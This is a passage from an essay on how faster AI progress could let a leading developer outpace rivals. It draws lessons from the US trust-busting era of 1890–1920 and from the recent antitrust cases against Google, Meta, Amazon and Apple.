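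| Speed of progress | Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month lag | Lag that gives a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 5.5 months | 2.1 times | 18 months |
| Twice as fast | 2.75 months | 4.5 times | 9 months |
| Five times as fast | 1.1 months | 44 times | 3.7 months |
| Ten times as fast | 0.55 months | about 1,900 times | 1.8 months |

Nobody knows whether a tenfold advantage would be decisive, and the length of the tasks an AI can complete is only a rough guide to what it could do to its owner's opponents. The larger numbers also extrapolate the trend far beyond anything measured. But whatever the exact numbers, the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster. At the present speed, followers would have to fall a year and a half behind before the leader had a tenfold advantage. If progress became about four times as fast, today's lag would be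 enough to give it one.

If AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace, slightly more than the 37 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. A government that far behind would be defending itself with the equivalent of GPT-4 against someone with the equivalent of GPT-5.5, and being able to catch up within months would be little comfort.

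The calculation assumes that the lag stays the same in months, which depends on who benefits from the faster research. If the followers speed up as much as the leader, a six-month lag shrinks to about 18 days at ten times the speed, and the leader's advantage stays at 2.1 times. That could happen if the leader sold its best research models to everyone or if open models were nearly as useful for research. If only the leader speeds up, the followers fall much further behind than the table shows. After six months, the leader would have made 60 months' worth of progress at today's pace, while its followers would have made six.

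Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most intelligent tools and requiring companies to share research results. But the more useful a model is for research, the more reason a leader has to keep it to itself. Published estimates of how far followers lag compare released models, so they would not include a withheld one. Automated researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so a shortage of chips might slow the leader's feedback loop, though it would slow the followers' research more if they had a tenth of the leader's supply.

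How much time a leader needs also depends on what it wants to do. Replacing a country's workforce or equipping an army would take years even with excellent AI, so rivals six months behind would have plenty of time to respond. Breaking into computers is much faster. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that is six to seven months behind in hacking, could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. An attacker with a better model than anyone else's would have months to use it before its victims could test their defences against a comparable model.

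This is a problem for Goldstein and Salib's innovation argument. A developer recovers its costs during its months of exclusive advantage, when it can also do things that nobody else can. At the present pace of research, that is mostly a good deal for the public, which pays high prices for a short time and gets better models. But if AI research becomes several times faster, an advantage just long enough to pay for the next model could also be long enough to make competition irrelevant.

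## What trust-busting did to the power of the trusts, 1890 to 1920

Companies could build overwhelming leads long before AI. Standard Oil's share of the American petroleum industry grew from about 4 per cent at the start of the 1870s to 90 per cent by the end of the decade. Between 1890 and 1920, Congress, the courts and several presidents tried to control Standard Oil and the many large combinations that followed it. The government won some famous cases, but the owners of the trusts often remained as powerful as before.

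The main complaint against Standard Oil was about how its president, John D. Rockefeller, treated his rivals, not about high prices. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux (2019) points out in *The Problem of Bigness* that the price of refined oil fell during the 1870s from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10. In 1872 several railways planned to give a chosen group of refiners a discount on their own oil and a payment for the oil their competitors shipped. The plan collapsed within months, but by then other Cleveland refiners had sold out to Rockefeller at prices they thought too low, and he was big enough to demand more discounts.

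Standard Oil also gave $250,000 to the fund that the Republican organiser Marcus Hanna raised to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. Hanna had earlier warned Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, that suing to take away the company's charter was "a great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. Watson won in 1892, and the court made the company leave the trust, an arrangement in which a single board voted the shares of all its companies. Standard Oil then moved its legal home to New Jersey and regrouped its companies under a holding company, which owned their shares, so Rockefeller kept his monopoly under a new legal form.

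### The farmers' revolt and the Sherman Act

Farmers and small merchants had been fighting the railways since soon after the Civil War. According to White's *From Antimonopoly to Antitrust* (2023), they saw a monopolist as anyone who could deny others reasonable access to something they needed. A railway did this when it charged one shipper more than another, even if freight rates in general were falling.

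The Grange, a farmers' organisation, helped to win state commissions to regulate the railways. But railways corrupted some of the commissions, and many railways were larger than the states that tried to regulate them. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate interstate traffic. Congress responded by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, but worded its powers so vaguely that by 1900 the courts had reversed more than half of the commission's decisions brought before them.

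These defeats split the movement. Some members still hoped to restore competition, while the Farmers' Alliance, a network of farmers' cooperatives, wanted the government to own the railways and the telegraph. It took the Post Office as its model of an efficient enterprise.

The Sherman Act did little for either side. White describes it largely as a Republican answer to Democrats, who called the tariff on imports the "mother of trusts" and wanted to cut it. Only one member of Congress voted against the act, and Senator James George of Mississippi voted for it after calling it "utterly worthless". Investors may have agreed with him. Smythe reports in *The Supreme Court and the Trusts* that the economist Werner Troesken found the act's passage had little effect on the trusts' share prices.

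At a conference in Chicago in 1899, crowds cheered Bryan when he called for a federal power "to destroy every trust in the country". The economists there got less applause. They wanted to find out what each trust did to prices and wages before condemning it, and White thinks the laws of the next 15 years followed their approach rather than Bryan's. He places Brandeis closer to those economists than to the farmers, a view few neo-Brandeisians would welcome.

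### The merger wave

By 1899 the economy was changing much faster than the law. Between the mid-1890s and 1904 about 1,800 firms merged into nearly 160 combinations. On Lamoreaux's cautious estimates, half of the combinations started with more than 40 per cent of their markets and a third with more than 70 per cent. The biggest was United States Steel, formed in 1901 with about 60 per cent of the country's basic steel capacity. Its founders valued it at $1.4 billion, more than three times the federal budget.

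*Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (Bittlingmayer 1984) argues that antitrust law helped cause the mergers. In *E. C. Knight* (1895), the Supreme Court refused to undo the sugar trust's purchase of four rivals, because it classed refining as manufacturing rather than interstate commerce. Between 1897 and 1899, federal courts condemned price-fixing agreements among railways and makers of iron pipe. Firms that wanted to stop competing could no longer safely agree to fix prices, but merging appeared to be legal.

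Bittlingmayer allows that these firms may have had motives besides monopoly profits. He illustrates their problem with two taxis, each with room for two passengers, and three strangers who would each pay up to $7 to get to the airport. A trip costs the driver $6 with one passenger or two. It would be best for both cabs to go, but the drivers undercut each other until the fare reaches $3, at which only a full cab breaks even. One driver gives up, the other raises the fare to $7, and the first comes back. An agreement on fares or a merger would end this cycle. Railways and steelmakers also had heavy fixed costs, and an agreement, unlike a merger, let each owner keep running his own business.

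The timing fits his theory. Mergers absorbed 69 manufacturing and mining firms in 1897, 303 in 1898 and 1,208 in 1899. After an appeals court ruled against the pipe makers in February 1898, the trade journal *Iron Age* wrote that the decision seemed likely to drive manufacturers to "actual consolidation". By 1899 the six pipe makers were part of one company.

But the government brought only seven cases against agreements between competitors from 1895 to 1899, when hundreds of cartels were operating. Britain, which had no Sherman Act, also had a merger wave in these years. Bittlingmayer replies that the American wave involved about 17 times as much capital and rose more sharply. Smythe objects that *E. C. Knight* put both mergers and agreements confined to manufacturing beyond the act's reach, so it gave manufacturers no clear reason to prefer merging. He thinks the mergers and the rulings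 were both responses to the same changes in technology and business.

Lamoreaux argues in *The Great Merger Movement* that a depression was the main cause of the mergers. Manufacturers had invested heavily in mass production just before the slump of 1893, then fought price wars that no agreement could stop. When share prices recovered, they merged. This explains why firms were so desperate to stop competing, and the rulings Bittlingmayer cites probably explain why some merged instead of trying another agreement. A law that forbids cooperation between firms but tolerates mergers can therefore concentrate ownership.

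Most of the new giants did not stay dominant. When they raised their prices, new firms entered and took their customers. Shaw Livermore followed 136 important mergers up to 1932 and classed 37 per cent as complete failures and only 44 per cent as successes. Competition therefore caused much of the decline in the trusts' power that people later credited to trust-busters. Combinations stayed dominant mainly where they could keep new firms out.

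### Who owned the pieces

Theodore Roosevelt became president in September 1901, after an assassin shot William McKinley. *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy* (Baker, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that firms that had merged lost more of their stock-market value than others after the assassination, with a similar pattern when Roosevelt brought his first antitrust suit. The law had not changed, so investors evidently thought its force depended on who was president.

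Roosevelt's first target was Northern Securities, a holding company for competing railways. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Northern Securities Case* describes how the railway magnates James J. Hill and Edward Harriman fought over the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy line, then made peace by setting up Northern Securities with the banker J. P. Morgan and Rockefeller. In 1904 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dissolve it.

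The company then had to give up its shares in two railways, the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific. Harriman wanted back the Northern Pacific shares he had put in, which would have given him control of that line. The company instead distributed its shares in both railways to its stockholders in proportion to their holdings, so somebody with a tenth of Northern Securities got a tenth of the shares it handed out in each railway. Harriman sued to stop this and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court (*Harriman v. Northern Securities Co.*, 1905). Hill and Morgan's group had owned most of the holding company, so the group now controlled both railways directly. The two railways still jointly owned the Burlington, and all three merged in 1970.

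The case showed that the Sherman Act applied to holding companies, which discouraged others from trying the same thing. The ruling did nothing to disperse control of the northwestern railways.

#### Standard Oil

In May 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil. It ruled that the company had set out to drive others from the business, though it held that size alone was not illegal. The parent had to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries among its own stockholders, so Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the parent, now owned about a quarter of each of 34 companies. Investors bid up the shares once they could see what the separate businesses earned. Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) puts Rockefeller's fortune at $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913.

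Standard Oil's share of American refining fell from about 90 per cent around 1880 to roughly 65 per cent before the 1911 breakup. Drillers had found oil in Texas, Oklahoma and California, and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco had grown up around those fields. These rivals kept growing after 1911, so the later fall in the combined share of Standard's successors is poor evidence that the breakup worked.

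Competition among the successors is a better test. At first they mostly kept to their old sales territories, and in 1917 the FTC blamed this partly on their having the same shareholders. During the 1920s, as shares changed hands and managers became more independent, they began to sell in each other's territories. Before the breakup, head office had refused the chemist William Burton about $1 million for a plant to get more petrol out of crude oil. After it, the directors of the Indiana company approved the plant themselves, an earlier sign of independence.

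The breakup eventually dispersed control, but it took about a decade, much longer than any AI developer has yet kept its lead. A court could speed this up by making large shareholders choose one of the new companies and sell their shares in the rest.

The breakup also did not affect Rockefeller's other businesses. His family was the largest shareholder in Colorado Fuel and Iron, a mining company whose workers went on strike in 1913. In April 1914 state militia and company guards attacked the strikers' tent camp at Ludlow, and about twenty people died, including eleven children. In January 1915 the commission that heard Brandeis's testimony also questioned Rockefeller's son about Ludlow. Colorado had other coal companies, so the company's ability to use armed force against strikers did not depend on a monopoly.

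#### Tobacco, explosives and steel

The Court condemned American Tobacco two weeks after Standard Oil. The main successors were a smaller American Tobacco, Liggett & Myers, P. Lorillard and R. J. Reynolds, and the old shareholders again received the shares. Competition came sooner than in oil. Reynolds launched Camel cigarettes in 1913, advertised them heavily and soon had the best-selling brand in the country. But a few firms still dominated the market, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the three largest for conspiring to monopolise it.

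The explosives maker DuPont lost its case in the same year. The court created two new competitors from DuPont's business in dynamite and blasting powder, which were sold to mines and quarries. The court let DuPont keep all its smokeless powder business, which supplied the armed forces, because military officers testified that dividing it would harm national defence. The military also protected AT&T, another of its suppliers, in the 1950s.

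In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up U.S. Steel, ruling by four votes to three that "the law does not make mere size an offense". Brandeis, who had criticised the company in public, took no part. U.S. Steel's chairman, Elbert Gary, had held dinners at which steelmakers discussed their prices. The majority reasoned that a company that needed its competitors' help could not be a monopolist. U.S. Steel's share of steel output had also fallen from about two-thirds to about half.

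But U.S. Steel had bought up much of the country's best iron ore, and Lamoreaux credits that ore with keeping the company at the head of a tight oligopoly for decades. She counts the failure to stop such purchases among the main weaknesses of antitrust policy. AI is in a similar position, since the ranking of models has changed quickly while the supply of chips has stayed concentrated.

#### What the survivors learned

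Prosecution could change a firm's behaviour without making it smaller. After an injunction ended their price-fixing pool in 1902, the three largest meatpackers formed a jointly owned company, National Packing, from several smaller firms each had bought, and used it to keep prices steady. A jury acquitted its directors in 1912, but the packers wanted no more litigation and announced the next day that they would dissolve it. They bought control of stockyards instead. The top five firms supplied 75 per cent of the interstate beef market in 1907–08 and 81 per cent in 1916–17. In 1920 they agreed to sell the stockyards.

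Other large companies turned to advertising, research laboratories and patents, or bought their suppliers and distributors. Two-thirds of the 100 largest firms of 1903 had closed or shrunk within two decades, whereas more than 90 per cent of the 100 largest of 1919 were at least as big half a century later. Big companies were safer under the new laws than before, partly because they had learned which methods would keep them out of court.

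### The law against unions

Judges also used antitrust law against workers. In 1894 the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, in support of strikers at the company that made them. The attorney general, Richard Olney, a former railway lawyer, obtained an injunction that relied partly on the Sherman Act. President Grover Cleveland sent in troops, and a judge jailed Debs for six months for contempt, without a jury trial. In May 1895, four months after letting the sugar trust keep almost all of the country's sugar refining, the Supreme Court upheld the injunction on the broader ground that the federal government could protect interstate commerce and the mail.

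The next big case began in Danbury, Connecticut, where the hatters' union wanted to organise Dietrich Loewe's factory. When a strike failed in 1902, the union asked people across the country not to buy his hats. In 1908 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the boycott restrained interstate trade, so Loewe could claim three times his losses. Courts eventually awarded him about $250,000. Individual union members owed the money, and a court had seized their homes and savings as security at Loewe's request.

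Congress tried to fix this in the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 6 declares that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and Section 20 limits injunctions in disputes between employers and employees. Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, compared the act to Magna Carta. In 1921, over Brandeis's dissent, the Supreme Court decided that Section 20 protected only workers in a direct dispute with their own employer, so courts could still forbid the boycotts that Gompers had hoped to protect. Congress did not bar federal judges from issuing most of these injunctions until 1932.

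These cases matter because unions were the check that Brandeis most wanted. White describes how such a check might have worked in the coal mines of the Midwest. From 1886, miners and mine owners met in a Joint Convention to agree on wages and limit competition. Each side had the same number of votes, and each of sixteen districts had to consent to its own rules, so nobody could impose terms alone. Owners kept their separate mines, workers had a real say, and consumers paid more for coal.

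The arrangement plainly restrained trade. Railways and the slump of 1893 destroyed it, rather than antitrust law, but a court applying the Sherman Act strictly could easily have done so. A law meant to stop companies from combining can also stop weaker people from combining against them.

### The choice of 1912

All the candidates in the 1912 presidential election had to say what they would do about the trusts. Roosevelt, running for a new Progressive Party, thought large companies were permanent and wanted a strong federal commission to supervise them. Woodrow Wilson, advised by Brandeis, wanted to forbid the practices by which monopolies grew, so that competition would restrain companies. He warned that "if monopoly persists, monopoly will always sit at the helm of the government". President William Howard Taft, who had brought more antitrust suits in one term than Roosevelt had in nearly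 two, defended the courts. Debs, by then a socialist, wanted public ownership and won about 6 per cent of the vote.

Roosevelt's record shows what could go wrong with his plan. During the financial panic of 1907, Gary and a colleague went to the White House and told him that U.S. Steel would buy a rival, Tennessee Coal and Iron, to save a brokerage firm from collapse. Roosevelt had to decide in a morning, based on what the buyers had told him. He said he would not object, and U.S. Steel got a competitor with large reserves of ore and coal. Taft's administration later cited the purchase in its suit against the company, which infuriated Roosevelt.

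Roosevelt already had a weaker version of his commission in the Bureau of Corporations, which Congress created in 1903 to investigate large firms and expose the bad ones. Its 1905 report on meatpacking largely cleared the industry because it found prices and profits reasonable, and did not address whether the packers had bullied other businesses. The public was so angry that Roosevelt ordered a supplement, which never appeared. Worse, a court ruled that prosecutors could not use the bureau's evidence against the packers.

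Wilson's approach had a weakness too, because restoring competition requires a court to split a company properly, and no court had done so quickly in the 1911 cases. But a supervisor with broad discretion over a few giant firms either holds much of their power himself or depends on them for information. Crane's plan to have regulators approve an AI firm's aims instead of dividing the firm belongs to Roosevelt's side of this argument.

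After winning, Wilson adopted parts of both sides' plans. The Clayton Act listed forbidden practices, as he had promised. Brandeis and others persuaded him that no list could be complete, so he also accepted a permanent commission, the FTC. It could not license companies or set their prices, and Congress divided control of it among five commissioners. It therefore threatened liberty much less than the commission Roosevelt wanted, but it also threatened the trusts less. Courts threw out most of its complaints in the early 1920s, and business interests had largely captured it by the end of the decade, though it recovered in the 1930s.

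AT&T avoided a court case by making a bargain with the new administration. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, one of its vice-presidents, wrote to the attorney general and promised that AT&T would sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and connect independent ones to its long-distance lines. The sale separated control of the telephone and the telegraph, but independent companies that gained access to AT&T's lines had less reason to build a rival long-distance network. In 1921 Congress allowed telephone mergers again, subject to approval by regulators. AT&T's share of the country's telephones rose from about half in 1907 to about four-fifths by the mid-1930s.

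### Did big business write the reforms?

Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that results like these were intended. Like Lamoreaux, he started from the fact that most mergers had failed to suppress competition, and he concluded that leading businessmen turned to the federal government for the stability they could not get from the market. Gary told a congressional committee in 1911 that he would accept government control, even of prices. The largest meatpackers supported federal inspection, which reassured foreign buyers and burdened small competitors more. White adds that Western Union welcomed the Interstate Commerce Commission because it hoped to avoid a public telegraph.

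But big business also fought some of these measures and lost. Standard Oil's executives lobbied so clumsily against the Bureau of Corporations that Roosevelt published one of their telegrams to help pass the bill. Bittlingmayer found repeated efforts between 1900 and 1910 to legalise "reasonable" agreements between competitors, but Congress did not do so. The historian Albro Martin, in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), argued that federal regulators held down railway rates until the railways could not afford to invest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the railways designed the system. Elizabeth Sanders, in *Roots of Reform* (1999), traced the votes for the main reforms to members of Congress from farming districts.

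Kolko's evidence better explains how the reforms turned out than where they came from. Farmers and their allies created the pressure, and large companies then worked to make the result tolerable. A company that supports a weak commission may want it for its own sake, or may only prefer it to hostile state legislatures or public ownership. OpenAI's requests for national rules could be read either way. One way to tell is whether a company still wants the rule after the harsher alternative has gone away.

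### Election money and taxes

Some of the measures aimed most directly at political power were campaign finance laws rather than antitrust laws. After the scandal over insurers' gifts to politicians, the Tillman Act of 1907 banned corporate contributions to campaigns for national office. Nineteen states had similar laws by the end of 1908. The federal ban would have covered a payment like Standard Oil's $250,000 to Hanna's fund, which no breakup could have prevented. But the act created no agency to enforce the ban, and it left Rockefeller free to give his own money.

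The Seventeenth Amendment of 1913 let voters, rather than state legislators, choose senators, which made it harder to buy a Senate seat. Standard Oil's enemies had accused the company of bribing Ohio's legislature to elect Henry Payne, its treasurer's father, though an investigation proved nothing. After the amendment, anyone attempting such a scheme would have had to win over an electorate instead of a few dozen politicians.

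The federal income tax, also introduced in 1913, at first had a top rate of 7 per cent. To pay for the First World War, Congress raised the top rate to 77 per cent by 1918 and added an estate tax, but it cut the top income tax rate to 25 per cent by 1925. While the high rates lasted, they did more than the Standard Oil decree to slow the growth of large fortunes. They did not change who controlled the companies, because a shareholder who paid $77 in tax on his last $100 of dividends still had the same shares and the same votes at company meetings.

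Nobody can neatly separate the effects of these laws from those of the antitrust cases and the war, but together they seem to have calmed the public. Lamoreaux cites a study of newspapers in which the share of mentions of "monopoly" that were unfavourable fell from about 75 per cent in the late nineteenth century to a little over half from the 1920s. She thinks the reforms probably helped people to accept big business. A neo-Brandeisian might reply that big business still had its power, even though people had stopped objecting to it.

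### A century of rising concentration

The longest data series on big business begins near the end of this period. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics to estimate the largest companies' share of American corporate assets. The top 1 per cent of corporations held 70 per cent of assets in 1931 and 97 per cent in 2018, and the share of the top 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. In manufacturing, for which older records survive, the 100 largest firms held around 20 per cent of assets in 1909 and more than 50 per cent by the 1970s.

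Lamoreaux, relying on earlier estimates, saw no clear trend in concentration between about 1909 and 1958. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because much of the rise came after the 1950s. The top 1 per cent of manufacturers held an average of 67 per cent of manufacturing assets in the 1930s, 70 per cent in the 1950s and 85 per cent in the 1970s.

The new figures show that trust-busting did not return the American economy to small producers, as many of the farmers had hoped it would. The consumer welfare standard is also unlikely to be the only cause of the growth of large companies, because courts adopted it after most of the rise in manufacturing concentration had happened. Concentration in manufacturing rose quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, when judges and officials were unusually hostile to it.

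These figures are much weaker evidence about monopoly. The top 1 per cent contained about 4,600 corporations in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010. Thousands of companies in different industries can own nearly everything and still compete fiercely. Nationwide concentration can even rise while local competition increases, for example when two supermarket chains expand into each other's towns. Kwon and colleagues found no long-term trend in profits as a share of sales, and they say they are not judging market power or competition policy.

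The figures also don't show who controlled the companies. In 1912 they would have counted Standard Oil's 34 successors as separate firms, although the same shareholders owned them all. The series starts in 1918, after the merger wave and the breakups of 1911, so it can't be used to compare concentration before and after those events. Concentration might have risen faster without antitrust law, or at the same speed.

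## What the cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple have changed

Since 2020 the US government has brought monopoly cases against four of the largest technology companies. It won both cases against Google and lost its case against Meta. It filed the cases against Amazon and Apple later. No judge has ordered a breakup like Standard Oil's.

| Case | Complaint | Finding | Breakup the government wanted | Latest stage |
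|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | Illegal monopoly, August 2024 | Sale of the Chrome browser, and possibly of Android later | Limits on conduct, December 2025; both sides have appealed |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | Illegal monopoly, April 2025 | Sale of its ad exchange and its ad server for publishers | Limits on conduct, September 2026 |
| Meta | December 2020 | No current monopoly, November 2025 | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | FTC appeal |
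| Amazon | September 2023 | None yet | Left open | Trial due in March 2027 |
| Apple | March 2024 | None yet | Left open | Judge refused to dismiss the case, June 2025 |

### Google's search monopoly

Google first won its users with a better search engine, as even its critic Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute accepts (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). The lawsuit challenged how Google kept them, by paying browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the default search engine. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. Search engines improve by using data on what people want and which results they click, so rivals that saw few searches could not improve enough to attract more. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the default agreements broke the Sherman Act.

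The government asked him to make Google sell Chrome, to provide for a possible sale of Android later, and to ban payments for default placement. He refused all three in September 2025 and explained why in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He thought the government had "overreached" in seeking the sales, because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. He also thought a ban on payments would hurt the companies that receive them, in some cases cripplingly. He instead ordered six years of conduct remedies, mainly an end to exclusive contracts and a duty to share some data with competitors.

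Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole judgment, including the finding that it broke the law (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*). The Justice Department and the states want Mehta to reconsider the payment ban. They argue that he never decided whether competition could recover without one, and that "a competitive window may close" in the meantime (MLex, 2026). Without a ban, the states say, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026.

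### How AI entered the remedy

The liability trial in the Google search case began in September 2023, more than nine months after ChatGPT came out, but no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did, and Judge Mehta wrote that AI had "changed the course of this case".

The growth of AI was one reason the judge in the Google search case did not force the company to sell Chrome. Tens of millions of people were already asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. He thought AI companies were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft (The Decoder, *Ironically generative AI gave Google an advantage in the US antitrust proceedings*). A forced sale seemed less necessary if new competitors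 were about to challenge Google anyway.

But AI also gave Mehta a reason to extend the remedy beyond search, because Google could have used the same kind of contracts to make its chatbot, Gemini, the default on most phones. Google objected that it had no market power in chatbots and that the lawsuit had not been about them. Mehta replied that a court may forbid the same type of conduct it found illegal, even for a product the company does not dominate. Without that ruling, the government would have had to wait for Google to monopolise chatbots and then sue again.

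The judge's forecast about competition is harder to defend. He found that no rival had yet taken market share from Google and that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines. He admitted that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which is "not exactly a judge's forte". Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that events since then have contradicted his forecast. That is too strong, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and Google does face competition for their questions. But Google is also one of the leading AI developers, so if chatbots replaced search engines, it could lose its search monopoly and still be one of the few companies that control the new technology.

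#### Which contracts are barred

Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025 and explained its terms in a second opinion, also published as the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google may not require a phone maker to take one product in order to get another. Google had proposed wording that would, in effect, have let it offer Google Maps only to companies that also distributed Gemini. Mehta called this a "semantic head fake" and applied the same restrictions to Gemini as to search. The restrictions also cover unwritten conditions, so Google cannot refuse to license its app store to a company that turns Gemini down.

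Google's contracts for default placement must end after one year. Google wanted longer contracts that its partners could leave each year, but Mehta doubted that this would give them more freedom in practice, since they had usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else. With a fixed end date, partners have to renegotiate every year and competitors know when to bid. The rule is also easier to enforce. Google also cannot make its payment for one device or search box depend on what the partner does with another. Apple could therefore make Gemini the default on some iPhones and a competitor's chatbot the default on others without losing Google's payments for the first group.

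Google may still pay for each of those places, so a competitor that wants one has to outbid Google or offer something worth more than Google's payment.

#### What Google must share, and with whom

Google must share data from its web index, the catalogue of pages that a search engine consults to answer a query, and data on how users interact with its results. It does not have to share its advertising data, because the government did not show how that would increase competition.

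Competitors can also buy Google's search results and text ads and show them to their own users, an arrangement called syndication. Mehta intended this as temporary help for companies still building their own search technology. Google has to offer competitors terms no worse than its other customers get, and it cannot require them to display the results as a list of blue links, a format OpenAI had said it did not want to copy.

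Only a "Qualified Competitor" gets any of this. A company must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, or against companies that do. It must requalify every year. The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee.

A qualified company may use the shared data to improve its search engine or chatbot, but may not sell the data or pass it on without permission. It may not use the syndicated results to train language models.

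### Whether this helps small AI companies

Large AI companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft gain most from the contract rules because they can afford to bid against Google each year. A start-up with a good chatbot and little money has the same right to bid but may be unable to use it.

The data rules are somewhat more generous to smaller companies. Mehta named DuckDuckGo, a small privacy-focused search engine, as a company that should qualify easily, along with Microsoft and OpenAI. DuckDuckGo had worried that Google could reject its privacy protections on the grounds that they were not "ordinary" commercial terms, but the final wording mostly prevents that. A start-up would still have to pay for the required security and persuade officials that it has a serious plan. The national-security test would probably exclude the Chinese developers that make most of the strongest open-weight models,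 so the companies that do most to hold down the price of AI may not get any of the data.

The test is part of a remedy meant to reduce one company's influence, but it also gives officials some new power over which of that company's AI competitors receive valuable data. Officials could favour companies that please the president, or find a security risk in one that does not. This power is far smaller than control of an AI model, and a company that is refused data can go to court.

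The judgment applies only to AI products for which answering general questions is a main function, so it covers the Gemini chatbot but not the AI in Google Photos or Gmail. It leaves Google in sole control of its chips, data centres and most capable unreleased models, which matter more for the power grabs that Hadshar describes.

In November 2024 the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of new investments. Mehta refused even this, because he saw no connection between Google's AI investments and its illegal contracts. His reasoning makes sense for a court that has to match the remedy to the offence, but it means a search case could do little about the links between large AI companies.

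### Google's advertising technology

When somebody opens a web page, software auctions the advertising spaces while the page loads. Google supplied the software that many publishers used to sell their space (DFP), ran the largest exchange for these auctions (AdX), and owned a popular tool that advertisers used to bid (AdWords). In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied DFP to AdX. According to Montoya, Google also made dozens of auction rules that favoured itself and led to publishers being overcharged.

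The Justice Department and 17 states asked Brinkema to make Google sell both AdX and DFP. On 2 September 2026 she refused, calling divestiture "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). She accepted Google's argument that courts do not use breakups to cure illegal tying, and she thought separating the software would be very complex. The government had not found a definite buyer either; possible buyers testified that they were interested but could not commit before examining the business.

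AI was also among Brinkema's reasons. Montoya reports that she thought it could "threaten the stability and growth" of this kind of advertising, although she acknowledged that AI was less advanced there than in search. Two judges have now treated possible disruption by AI as a reason not to break up a proven monopolist. Other dominant companies, including those that sell AI, are likely to use the same argument.

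Brinkema ordered Google to connect DFP to rival exchanges as well as it connects to AdX, and to let AdX bid for space that publishers sell through other software. She also barred AdWords from favouring Google's own exchange. The order lasts six years, not the fifteen the government requested, and does not cover DV360, the tool that the biggest advertisers use. The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome a "significant victory" and noted that Google's executives kept offering new concessions while testifying. It said it was still considering its options, which include an appeal.

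Like the 1956 AT&T settlement, Brinkema's order opened up a dominant company's technology without breaking up the company. The order also deals directly with access to customers, which the settlement neglected, so it could work better if the court's monitor enforces it well. Montoya doubts that six years will be long enough, and notes that authorities abroad had already found Google breaking the remedies they imposed for similar conduct.

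### Meta, Amazon and Apple

The FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It argued that Meta had bought them to avoid competing with them, and wanted Meta to sell both. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case after a trial in 2025 because he found that Meta was not a monopolist at the time of his ruling. He did not have to decide whether it had been one when it made the purchases.

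The result depended on what counted as the market. The FTC defined it as "personal social networking", in which people keep up with friends and family and Meta had few competitors. Boasberg thought Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube. In its reply to the FTC's appeal, Meta says posts by friends make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's (MediaPost 2026, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*). Those figures support Boasberg's view, but they partly reflect Meta's own choices, because Meta designs the feeds. The FTC was still pursuing the appeal in October.

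A case against an AI developer could easily fail in the same way. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's share of spending on generative AI was large enough that a court might have inferred monopoly power. If the government had sued then and the case had taken as long as the one against Meta, a judge would have ruled in late 2028, but OpenAI already had three close competitors by the spring of 2026.

In the Amazon case, the FTC says the company punishes sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, for example by pushing their products down its search results. Sellers who want to avoid this may have to raise their prices elsewhere, so even people who never shop at Amazon pay more. The trial is due to start in Seattle on 29 March 2027, though Amazon and the FTC have argued about whether to delay it (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). In August 2026 the FTC and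 22 states opened another case, alleging that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers on its site by more than $20 billion.

In its case against Apple, the Justice Department accuses the company of blocking or weakening products that would make it easier to switch from an iPhone to another phone, according to American Affairs' *Antitrust in the Digital Age*. These products include "super apps" that combine many services, games that run in the cloud, messaging with Android users, and other companies' smartwatches and digital wallets. The case could matter for AI if people begin to rely on assistants that need access to everything on their phones, because Apple decides which assistants get that access on iPhones.

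### Who was to blame for the missing breakups

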